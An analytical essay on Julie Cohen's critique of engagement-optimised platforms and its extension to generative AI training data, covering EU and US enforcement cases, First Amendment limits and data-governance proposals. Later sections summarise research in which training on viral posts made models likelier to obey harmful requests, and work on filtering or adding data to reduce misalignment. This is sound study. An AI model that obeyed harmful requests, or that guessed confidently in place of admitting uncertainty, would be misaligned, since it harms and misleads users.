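The European Commission's case against Meta tested the consent exception. From November 2023, Meta made EU users of Facebook and Instagram choose between paying for a version without ads and consenting to Meta combining their data to personalise ads. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million, about half a day of its 2024 revenue. It found that Meta should have offered an equivalent service that used less personal data. By then Meta had introduced a free option with less personalised ads, and in December 2025 it agreed to give users a clearer choice between personalised and less personalised ads from January 2026.

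This benefits people who choose the second option, because Meta may use less of their data. But the remedy is a better choice screen, the kind of reform that Cohen considers too shallow. Data on how many users choose less personalisation, and how much their feeds then differ from everyone else's, would help show whether she was right.

Slaughter and May's *Digital Regulation Essentials* describes financial sanctions under the DSA as limited and gives the first fine as €120 million. The Commission imposed it on X in December 2025 over misleading verification badges, an inadequate ad archive and obstacles to researchers, all of which concern deception or disclosure. In February 2026, however, the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling, autoplay and the recommendation system, broke the DSA. It suggested that TikTok might have to change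 these features. If that view becomes a final decision, the Commission will have used the risk rules, which Cohen thought too vague, to regulate the design of a feed.

Competition authorities have challenged Google's control of the market for ads on other companies' websites. In April 2025 Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised two parts of this market, the software publishers use to sell ad space and the exchange that auctions it. She rejected the claim about tools for advertisers, so her ruling is narrower than Cohen's statement that Google dominates every stage. At the remedies hearing that September, the Justice Department asked her to make Google sell its exchange, while Google offered to give rival systems better access. The same month, the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own exchange and ordered it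 to end its conflicts of interest. In November Google responded by proposing technical changes but not a sale.

A sale might lower fees and give publishers more of the money. But a regulator can win a large case about ownership without changing the pricing practices that worry Cohen. A new owner could still charge less for ads that came with better data, and every competing exchange would have the same reason to do so. These cases also concern banner ads around the web, not the ads that Facebook or YouTube sell in their own feeds.

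### Web3

Some technologists hope to escape the large platforms through "Web3", networks in which people communicate directly through shared protocols, communities set their own rules, and blockchains keep records that nobody can alter. Cohen expects such networks to become centralised again, because users go where other users are and new intermediaries will appear to route what they say. Even a network that stayed decentralised would run on phones whose operating systems can track behaviour, and people would still want news, entertainment and other content from companies that depend on advertising. Permanent records would also preserve harassment and lies.

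Cohen sees Web3 as a new version of the old free-speech thinking, since its supporters believe that changing who owns and controls the network will repair public debate. The simulation by Larooij and Törnberg gives her scepticism some support, because partisan clusters formed in it without any ads or tracking.

### The First Amendment objection

American companies would challenge most of these rules as restrictions on speech. Cohen says in the 2023 essay that limits on the business model are much more likely to survive in court than rules about content, and she cites earlier scholarship, including two of her own essays. Her *Public Utility for What?* (2026), which makes different proposals, about data used to train AI, sets the question aside. She says in a footnote that the First Amendment, properly understood, should not seriously threaten economic regulation of this kind, and that she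 must "bracket the question" to keep it from consuming the discussion. Setting the question aside is a fair way to explore ideas, but it gives legislators no reason to expect that judges will share her understanding of the First Amendment.

Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer, gives the fullest account of the danger in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021). The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Playboy* (2000) that laws burdening speech because of its content face the same strict scrutiny as laws banning it, so a law that orders platforms to demote certain posts is no safer constitutionally than one that orders them to delete those posts. Platforms facing liability would also demote lawful speech to protect themselves, and hardly anyone would notice. Keller remains as critical in *Regulated Democracy and Regulated Speech* (2025), arguing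 that courts have rightly struck down laws that let government set new rules for online speech, and that indirect routes have similar problems.

Cohen's footnote on Keller's 2021 essay mentions the fear of censorship but omits that Keller considers privacy and competition rules the most promising approach, with the fewest constitutional problems. The two disagree more about who should decide. Keller wants users to control how platforms use their data, or to choose a ranking system supplied by a newspaper or a church. Speakers who lost their audience would then have a weak case in court, because listeners had chosen not to hear them. Cohen replies, in effect, that many people would choose disinformation. Keller concedes that user choice cannot solve that problem, but doubts that the First Amendment would allow overriding people's preferences.

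The objection is stronger against some of Cohen's proposals than others. A ban on exporting location data looks the safest because it applies regardless of what anyone says. Fixed price periods would also treat every message alike. Price categories are riskier because they distinguish between speakers. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale and marketing use of doctors' prescription records, partly because it singled out particular speakers and uses. Broadcasters must give political candidates their lowest rates, but broadcasting law rests on the government's power to license scarce airwaves, and websites need no such licence.

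Keller also considers a "circuit breaker" rule that would limit any post once it spreads too fast, and thinks it might survive a court challenge. But the rule would restrict breaking news most, such as the video of George Floyd's death, and would favour people who already have an audience.

Cohen's stated purposes could also make her pricing rules harder to defend in court. She says they are meant chiefly to secure fair dealing between platforms and advertisers, but she introduces them as a way to stop the dashboard from favouring "polarization-enhancing content". A lawyer for Meta would quote the second description and argue that the government was trying to suppress certain messages. To defend the rules, legislators would need enough evidence of harm to advertisers and consumers to justify them without relying on the benefits to public debate.

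Balkin sees this strategy as part of a wider pattern he calls de-constitutionalisation. Reformers on the left and right try to turn disputes over online speech into technical or administrative questions, so that judges will defer to legislatures, as they did on economic regulation after the New Deal. He sympathises with much of this. He urges courts not to extend First Amendment protection for commercial speech and data in ways that block reform of business models, and he fears that companies will gain constitutional rights while individuals lose them. But his examples also support Keller's worry. Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 restricting how platforms moderate posts, and a federal appeals court upheld the Texas law by treating moderation as censorship instead of speech. Any government could use a theory that makes feeds easier to regulate, including one that wants feeds to show more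 posts from its own side.

The Supreme Court considered both laws in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). It set aside the appeals courts' decisions because neither court had properly examined everything the laws covered. The majority also said that a platform engages in expression when it applies its own standards to select and arrange posts in a feed, and that Texas could not interfere merely to produce a better balance of views. That reasoning makes laws about moderation harder to defend. But the majority expressly left open whether it applies to feeds that respond solely to what users do online, without regard to independent content standards. Cohen's description of engagement optimisation comes close to that case. A company that tells a court its feed simply gives people what they want, judging by their behaviour, may therefore weaken its own claim to be an editor. Most large feeds, however,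 both rank posts by predicted engagement and demote those that break the company's rules.

Courts have begun to consider the open question in cases about state laws on children's "addictive feeds". In November 2025 a divided panel of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, let the state enforce a law restricting young people's accounts while litigation continued. The law applies to platforms with features such as endless scrolling and personalised algorithms, and the majority thought the law probably did not depend on content.

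California's law is closer to a ranking rule, because it bars platforms from giving minors feeds based on their personal data unless a parent agrees. It limits the information a ranking system may use without specifying which posts should rank highest, and Cohen's essay lacks this kind of rule. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit declined to block that part of the law, though it blocked a requirement to hide "like" counts from minors by default. Judges may accept limits for children that they would reject for adults, so the ruling is only modest support for a general rule. The court also held that whether a personalised feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works, which a trade association could not establish for all its members at once. A platform that wants protection for its feed may therefore have to show a court how its ranking system applies the company's own judgements, and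 let its opponents examine the evidence.

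## Generative AI and the limits of public-utility regulation

Cohen's 2026 article *Public Utility for What?* extends the argument of her 2023 essay to generative AI, models such as ChatGPT that learn to produce text and images from huge collections of existing material. Much of that material comes from platforms. If engagement optimisation influenced what people posted there, she argues, it also influenced what the models learned. Governments have concentrated on the models and their uses, but she wants them to govern the data too. The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub at George Washington University likewise observes that American policymakers do not see data governance as a way to regulate AI.

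### Datasets as infrastructure

Cohen calls a dataset a "datastructure" when it is so large, and so many activities depend on it, that it functions as infrastructure. The term includes the arrangements for collecting, storing and exchanging the data. (In computer science, a "data structure" is a technical format for storing values.) People decide which data to include, how to label them and which to link, and at a large enough scale those decisions organise other people's activity. For example, whoever controls a mapping dataset can steer drivers towards or away from destinations across a whole city, not just control traffic on one road.

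Cohen describes three features of the free online content that developers collect for training. Users wrote much of it, in settings designed to encourage particular kinds of posts. Much of the rest is paid promotion, including sponsored articles and influencers' reviews, which may lead a model to give persuasion too much weight. A growing share is generated by AI. Cohen adds that, unlike a human reader, a model processes this material by finding patterns in tokens (words or fragments of words) and styles. The forms that platforms reward may therefore affect the model more than a human observer would expect.

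Cohen does not distinguish between several ways in which engagement could influence a model. Like counts do not enter the training text unless a developer includes them, and a post does not appear in it more often because more people read it. Popular material might gain weight because people copy it, but developers commonly remove copies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes deleting duplicates and near-duplicates before training. Most plausibly, people learn to write in the way feeds reward, and models learn from what they write. Cohen's evidence is mainly examples of output, such as an AI-generated scene of SpongeBob SquarePants flying a plane into the twin towers. These examples are suggestive, but they cannot establish which part of the training data was responsible.

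### Simulation and sociopathy

Cohen uses "simulation" for when a model invents information and presents it as fact, such as a citation to an article that does not exist. She avoids the usual word, "hallucination", because it suggests that a model can see and understand the world. She uses "sociopathy" for amoral or antisocial output, such as a fluent argument that one race is about to replace another. Engineers usually call this "misalignment". In her view, that word makes the problem seem mainly technical, when its origins are social and lie in how companies extract data from people. But "sociopathy" has the same fault she finds in "hallucination", because it is a human disorder.

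Cohen accepts that any model built on statistical patterns will sometimes produce fabricated information, but she argues that the risk is far greater when the data come from systems that boost conspiracy theories and public shaming. She considers four popular remedies and argues that none of them would change those data.

Supporters of open AI want developers to publish their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that outsiders can find faults. But companies that publish weights, including Meta, have kept the details of their datasets secret. Cohen compares alignment training, which adjusts a finished model to give better answers, to content moderation because both clean up the results without changing what produces them. Risk assessment, as in the European Union's AI Act, mostly examines models and their uses, so it can detect problems with data only indirectly. "Accelerationists"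 expect more data and computing power to fix the errors. Cohen answers that more of the same data is "virtually certain" to make them worse. Text generated by other models would repeat existing patterns, and some researchers have found that repeated training on it makes models incoherent, though Cohen notes that others dispute how serious this risk is.

### Training models on popular posts

An experiment by Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), reported in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, comes close to testing her main claim. They further trained four small language models on posts from Twitter, now X. Their "junk" posts were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. The control posts were longer than 100 tokens and had no such responses. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens. All the models then received the same brief training in following instructions.

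The researchers report the most detail for Meta's Llama 3 8B. When reasoning step by step, the original model scored 77.2% on a test of school science questions, compared with 72.1% after training on the control posts and 57.2% after training on the junk. A score for the risk of obeying harmful requests rose from 61.4 to 68 with the control posts and to 88.8 with the junk. Models trained on junk often answered without reasoning first. The researchers also tried defining junk as posts that another AI model judged sensational or superficial, and training on these generally had smaller effects. This favours Cohen, because it suggests that popularity identifies something an ordinary quality check would miss.

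Other results fit her account less well. When the team separated popularity from length, popularity had the larger effect on reasoning, but length had a much larger effect on safety. Choosing popular posts instead of ignored ones raised the harmful-request score by 6.4 points, while choosing short posts instead of long ones raised it by 28.6. Engagement therefore seems to explain only a small part of the change closest to what Cohen calls sociopathy. The control posts also raised the score for psychopathy on a personality test for language models, from 2.2 to 39.7, while the junk raised it to 75.7.

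The proportion of junk mattered too. When junk made up a fifth of the additional training data, the science score was 71.2% and the harmful-request score 68.6, almost the same as with no junk. Commercial developers mix platform posts with books, code, news and other material, so the all-junk result is a poor guide to their models. But Xing and colleagues found the damage hard to repair. After they increased the instruction training tenfold, to 50,000 examples, the best repaired model still scored 17.3 percentage points below the original on the science questions. This supports Cohen's doubts about fixing models afterwards, although large developers use far more extensive methods.

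### Errors from accurate data

Her explanation of invented facts faces a more basic challenge. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model would make them up even if everything in its training data were true. They compare producing a true statement with the easier job of judging whether a given statement is true. They imagine a test that is half true statements and half random errors, in which a model "accepts" any statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. They then prove that

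error rate of the output ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ,

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training data at that threshold. The last two terms are small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right and the model has learned its probabilities well. Birthdays are a good example, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern links a name to a date. A model can know a birthday only if it has seen it. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a standard estimate of how much the sample has missed altogether. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a newly trained model will invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives.

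Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it is uncertain, but most tests discourage this. They give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that doesn't guess when uncertain. Neither cause is related to platforms. Removing viral posts would not change how tests are scored, and removing a lot of text could even leave more facts that appear only once in the training data.

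The theorem does not refute Cohen, because it gives only a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues say that errors in the data may raise the rate, and Cohen could attribute the excess to platforms, though nobody in this debate has measured it. Kalai and colleagues also cite research showing that training on human preferences reduces false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Those are the falsehoods Cohen most associates with platform data, and developers reduced them with the kind of later adjustment she thinks cannot reach the root of the problem.

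Cohen's forecast about scaling has not fared well so far. She wrote of the "looming failure" of attempts to reach human-level intelligence by adding data and computing power, but by late 2026 the leading models were far more capable than those she discussed. Her narrower prediction, that scaling would make simulation and sociopathy worse, is harder to judge. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) that even the most advanced models still produce confident falsehoods. That finding does not show whether the problem has grown, and accuracy scores alone cannot show it either. Suppose one model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 40, while its successor gets 80 right and 20 wrong. The successor is more accurate but gives twice as many wrong answers. A fair test of Cohen's prediction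 would put the same questions to successive models, count wrong answers separately from refusals, and compare models trained with and without platform data.

### Can developers filter the problem out?

Recent work on filtering supports her view that training data deserve attention. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concerns dangerous abilities more than rudeness or false claims, but it argues that removing material before training is safer than relying on later safeguards, which are not yet robust. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), researchers predicted how data would affect a model and used the predictions to decide what to remove from a set of training conversations. On a multiple-choice test, their method added the least misalignment for three of four models and tied with an ordinary filter on the fourth. But that experiment involved later training, whereas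 Cohen is mostly concerned with the enormous datasets used in initial training.

Removing bad material is not always the best approach. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares deleting discussions of misbehaving AI with adding invented documents about AI that considers doing wrong and decides against it. Adding the documents improved behaviour more. One explanation is that a model trained without examples of bad choices is poorly prepared to recognise them, and the paper cites other research in which some toxic text in the training data eventually made models safer. This complicates Cohen's proposed restrictions, which are patterned on the law of chemicals that are hazardous in any amount.

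Filters also raise the danger of censorship. Cohen cites as a warning China's encouragement of developers to use approved datasets that reflect "core socialist values". She wants regulators to separate data quality from control of content, and to look at which signals a dataset overweights instead of which opinions it contains. The technology doesn't enforce that separation, because AI filters can remove abstract viewpoints as well as low-quality text, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment research could help censors. A rule based on popularity would at least not depend on opinion, but it would exclude even the clearest short posts along with clickbait.

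### The public-utility model

Public-utility regulation secures fair access to an essential service at fair rates. An electricity company, for example, may have no competitors because a second set of power lines would be wasteful. A regulator sets prices that give the company an adequate return and requires it to treat customers fairly.

Several American scholars have revived the public-utility idea for digital technology. K. Sabeel Rahman applied it to modern forms of private power in *The New Utilities* (2018). Morgan Ricks, Ganesh Sitaraman and their co-authors, in *Networks, Platforms, and Utilities*, define a utility broadly, as an essential, general-purpose service that users receive more or less continuously. In 2024, Tejas Narechania and Sitaraman proposed related tools for AI. They would use licensing, rights of access and limits on owning several stages of production to stop a few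 companies from controlling resources that others need. In Aspen Digital's *Future of AI Infrastructure*, Brandon Jackson proposes treating access to AI as a public utility.

Cohen supports wider access to data centres and computing power, but she argues that utility regulation was designed to distribute a service and does much less to control what goes into it or how engineers arrange the system. A regional electricity grid may run on coal, nuclear, wind or solar power. A city may draw its water from a river, an aquifer, a desalination plant or a watershed hundreds of miles away. Customers could pay the same fair price in every case, even though the effects on the climate or the aquifer differed enormously. She adds that regulation designed to secure cheap inputs has protected companies that now resist cleaner ones. Limits on power-station pollution came from environmental laws such as the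 Clean Air Act, not from utility regulation.

If a regulator gave every start-up fair access to a large platform's posts, more companies could build models, but their models would all inherit any flaws in the posts. Cheaper computing power could also make more companies dependent on huge data centres.

Supporters of the utility model can reply that it can cover more than prices and access. Many American states already require electricity companies to submit long-term plans for regulators to review, including which power sources they will use. Rahman's version of the model includes publicly provided alternatives and structural limits on companies. He and Zephyr Teachout also proposed banning behavioural advertising on platforms. Cohen calls that ban a very good idea and acknowledges it as an exception to her criticism, but she says it would not stop companies from collecting behavioural data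 and would affect AI training only indirectly.

If utility law can expand this far, the disagreement is partly about terminology. The lack of an agreed measure of how far engagement has distorted a dataset is a more serious problem for both sides. An electricity regulator that wants cleaner power can measure the carbon dioxide released per unit of electricity, but a data regulator without a comparable measure would struggle to set a limit under any legal model.

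### Disclosure laws

Cohen's first proposal could help develop such a measure. She would require developers to disclose where their data came from and how they organised it, though not necessarily the contents. She cites *Datasheets for Datasets*, a project that adapted the specification sheets supplied with electronic components. She argues that disclosure must be compulsory because financial regulation has shown the danger of trusting companies or private auditors to do it properly.

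Two laws now require some of this disclosure, including the EU's AI Act, which obliges developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, developers list their main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most scraped material. A reader could therefore learn that a developer relied heavily on a particular platform, but not whether the developer favoured popular posts.

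California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to post documentation about their training data before releasing a generative AI system to Californians (*Civil Code section 3111*). Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, counts twelve required topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, any cleaning or processing, and the use of synthetic data. The cleaning requirement is the closest to Cohen's concerns, since a developer answering honestly might disclose that it selected data by popularity.

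The disclosures so far have been broad. OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems under headings such as public material, partnerships and information from users. The law allows considerable vagueness. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup notes that legislators replaced a requirement to describe each dataset with one to provide a "high-level summary", partly to protect trade secrets. The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through general rules on unfair competition.

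Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is asking the courts to strike down AB 2013 as compelled speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law and criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in force. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) defends the law, arguing that the public needs to know more about systems that influence what people read and learn. LawAI, a legal research group, warns that the company's arguments would also threaten other AI transparency laws in California and New York. The case concerns disclosure, the mildest of Cohen's proposals, so a defeat for California would make the others harder to defend.

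### Restrictions, scale and public datasets

Her second proposal would keep three kinds of data out of AI training: behavioural data produced by and about engagement, data derived from paid promotion, and data from coordinated fake accounts. Regulators would also supervise the use of synthetic data. The first category is the most important and the least clear. If it means records of clicks, views and shares, a developer could delete them and still train on every viral post. If it includes the posts themselves, the rule could remove much of recent public debate from the training data, and someone would have to decide how much engagement was too much. Paid promotion is easier to define but can be hard to recognise, because an influencer may not disclose the payment.

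The third proposal deals with scale. Cohen would use government grants to encourage models that learn from smaller, carefully chosen datasets and need less computing power, and would have agencies refuse to buy systems that depend on distorted data or wasteful energy use. She doubts that higher prices or fines would restrain the largest companies, which can afford them. She also points out that Bitcoin miners avoided energy limits by moving abroad or hijacking other people's computers. She therefore calls for stronger measures against excessive consumption by the very rich, but doesn't say what they should be.

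Cohen argues that lawyers will need new concepts for this work, because they usually discuss data in terms of speech, property or privacy. A dataset could satisfy all three bodies of law and still have the faults she describes. Treating a dataset as speech overlooks its role as a working component of an AI system. Property law could require developers to pay for copyrighted material, but clickbait and propaganda are copyrighted too, so a licensed dataset might be no better than a scraped one. Privacy law protects personal data, but training sets contain much that is not about any identifiable person.

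Her last proposal is for publicly maintained datasets. Libraries are one model because they have long experience organising knowledge for public benefit. Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative is already a version of this. According to Foresight Institute's *The Most Boring Dataset in the World*, it prepares library, academic and government collections for AI training. Such collections give developers material that wasn't written to do well in a social media feed. But developers can add them to scraped web data without removing anything, so the collections would reduce the influence of platform content only if they replaced a substantial part of it.
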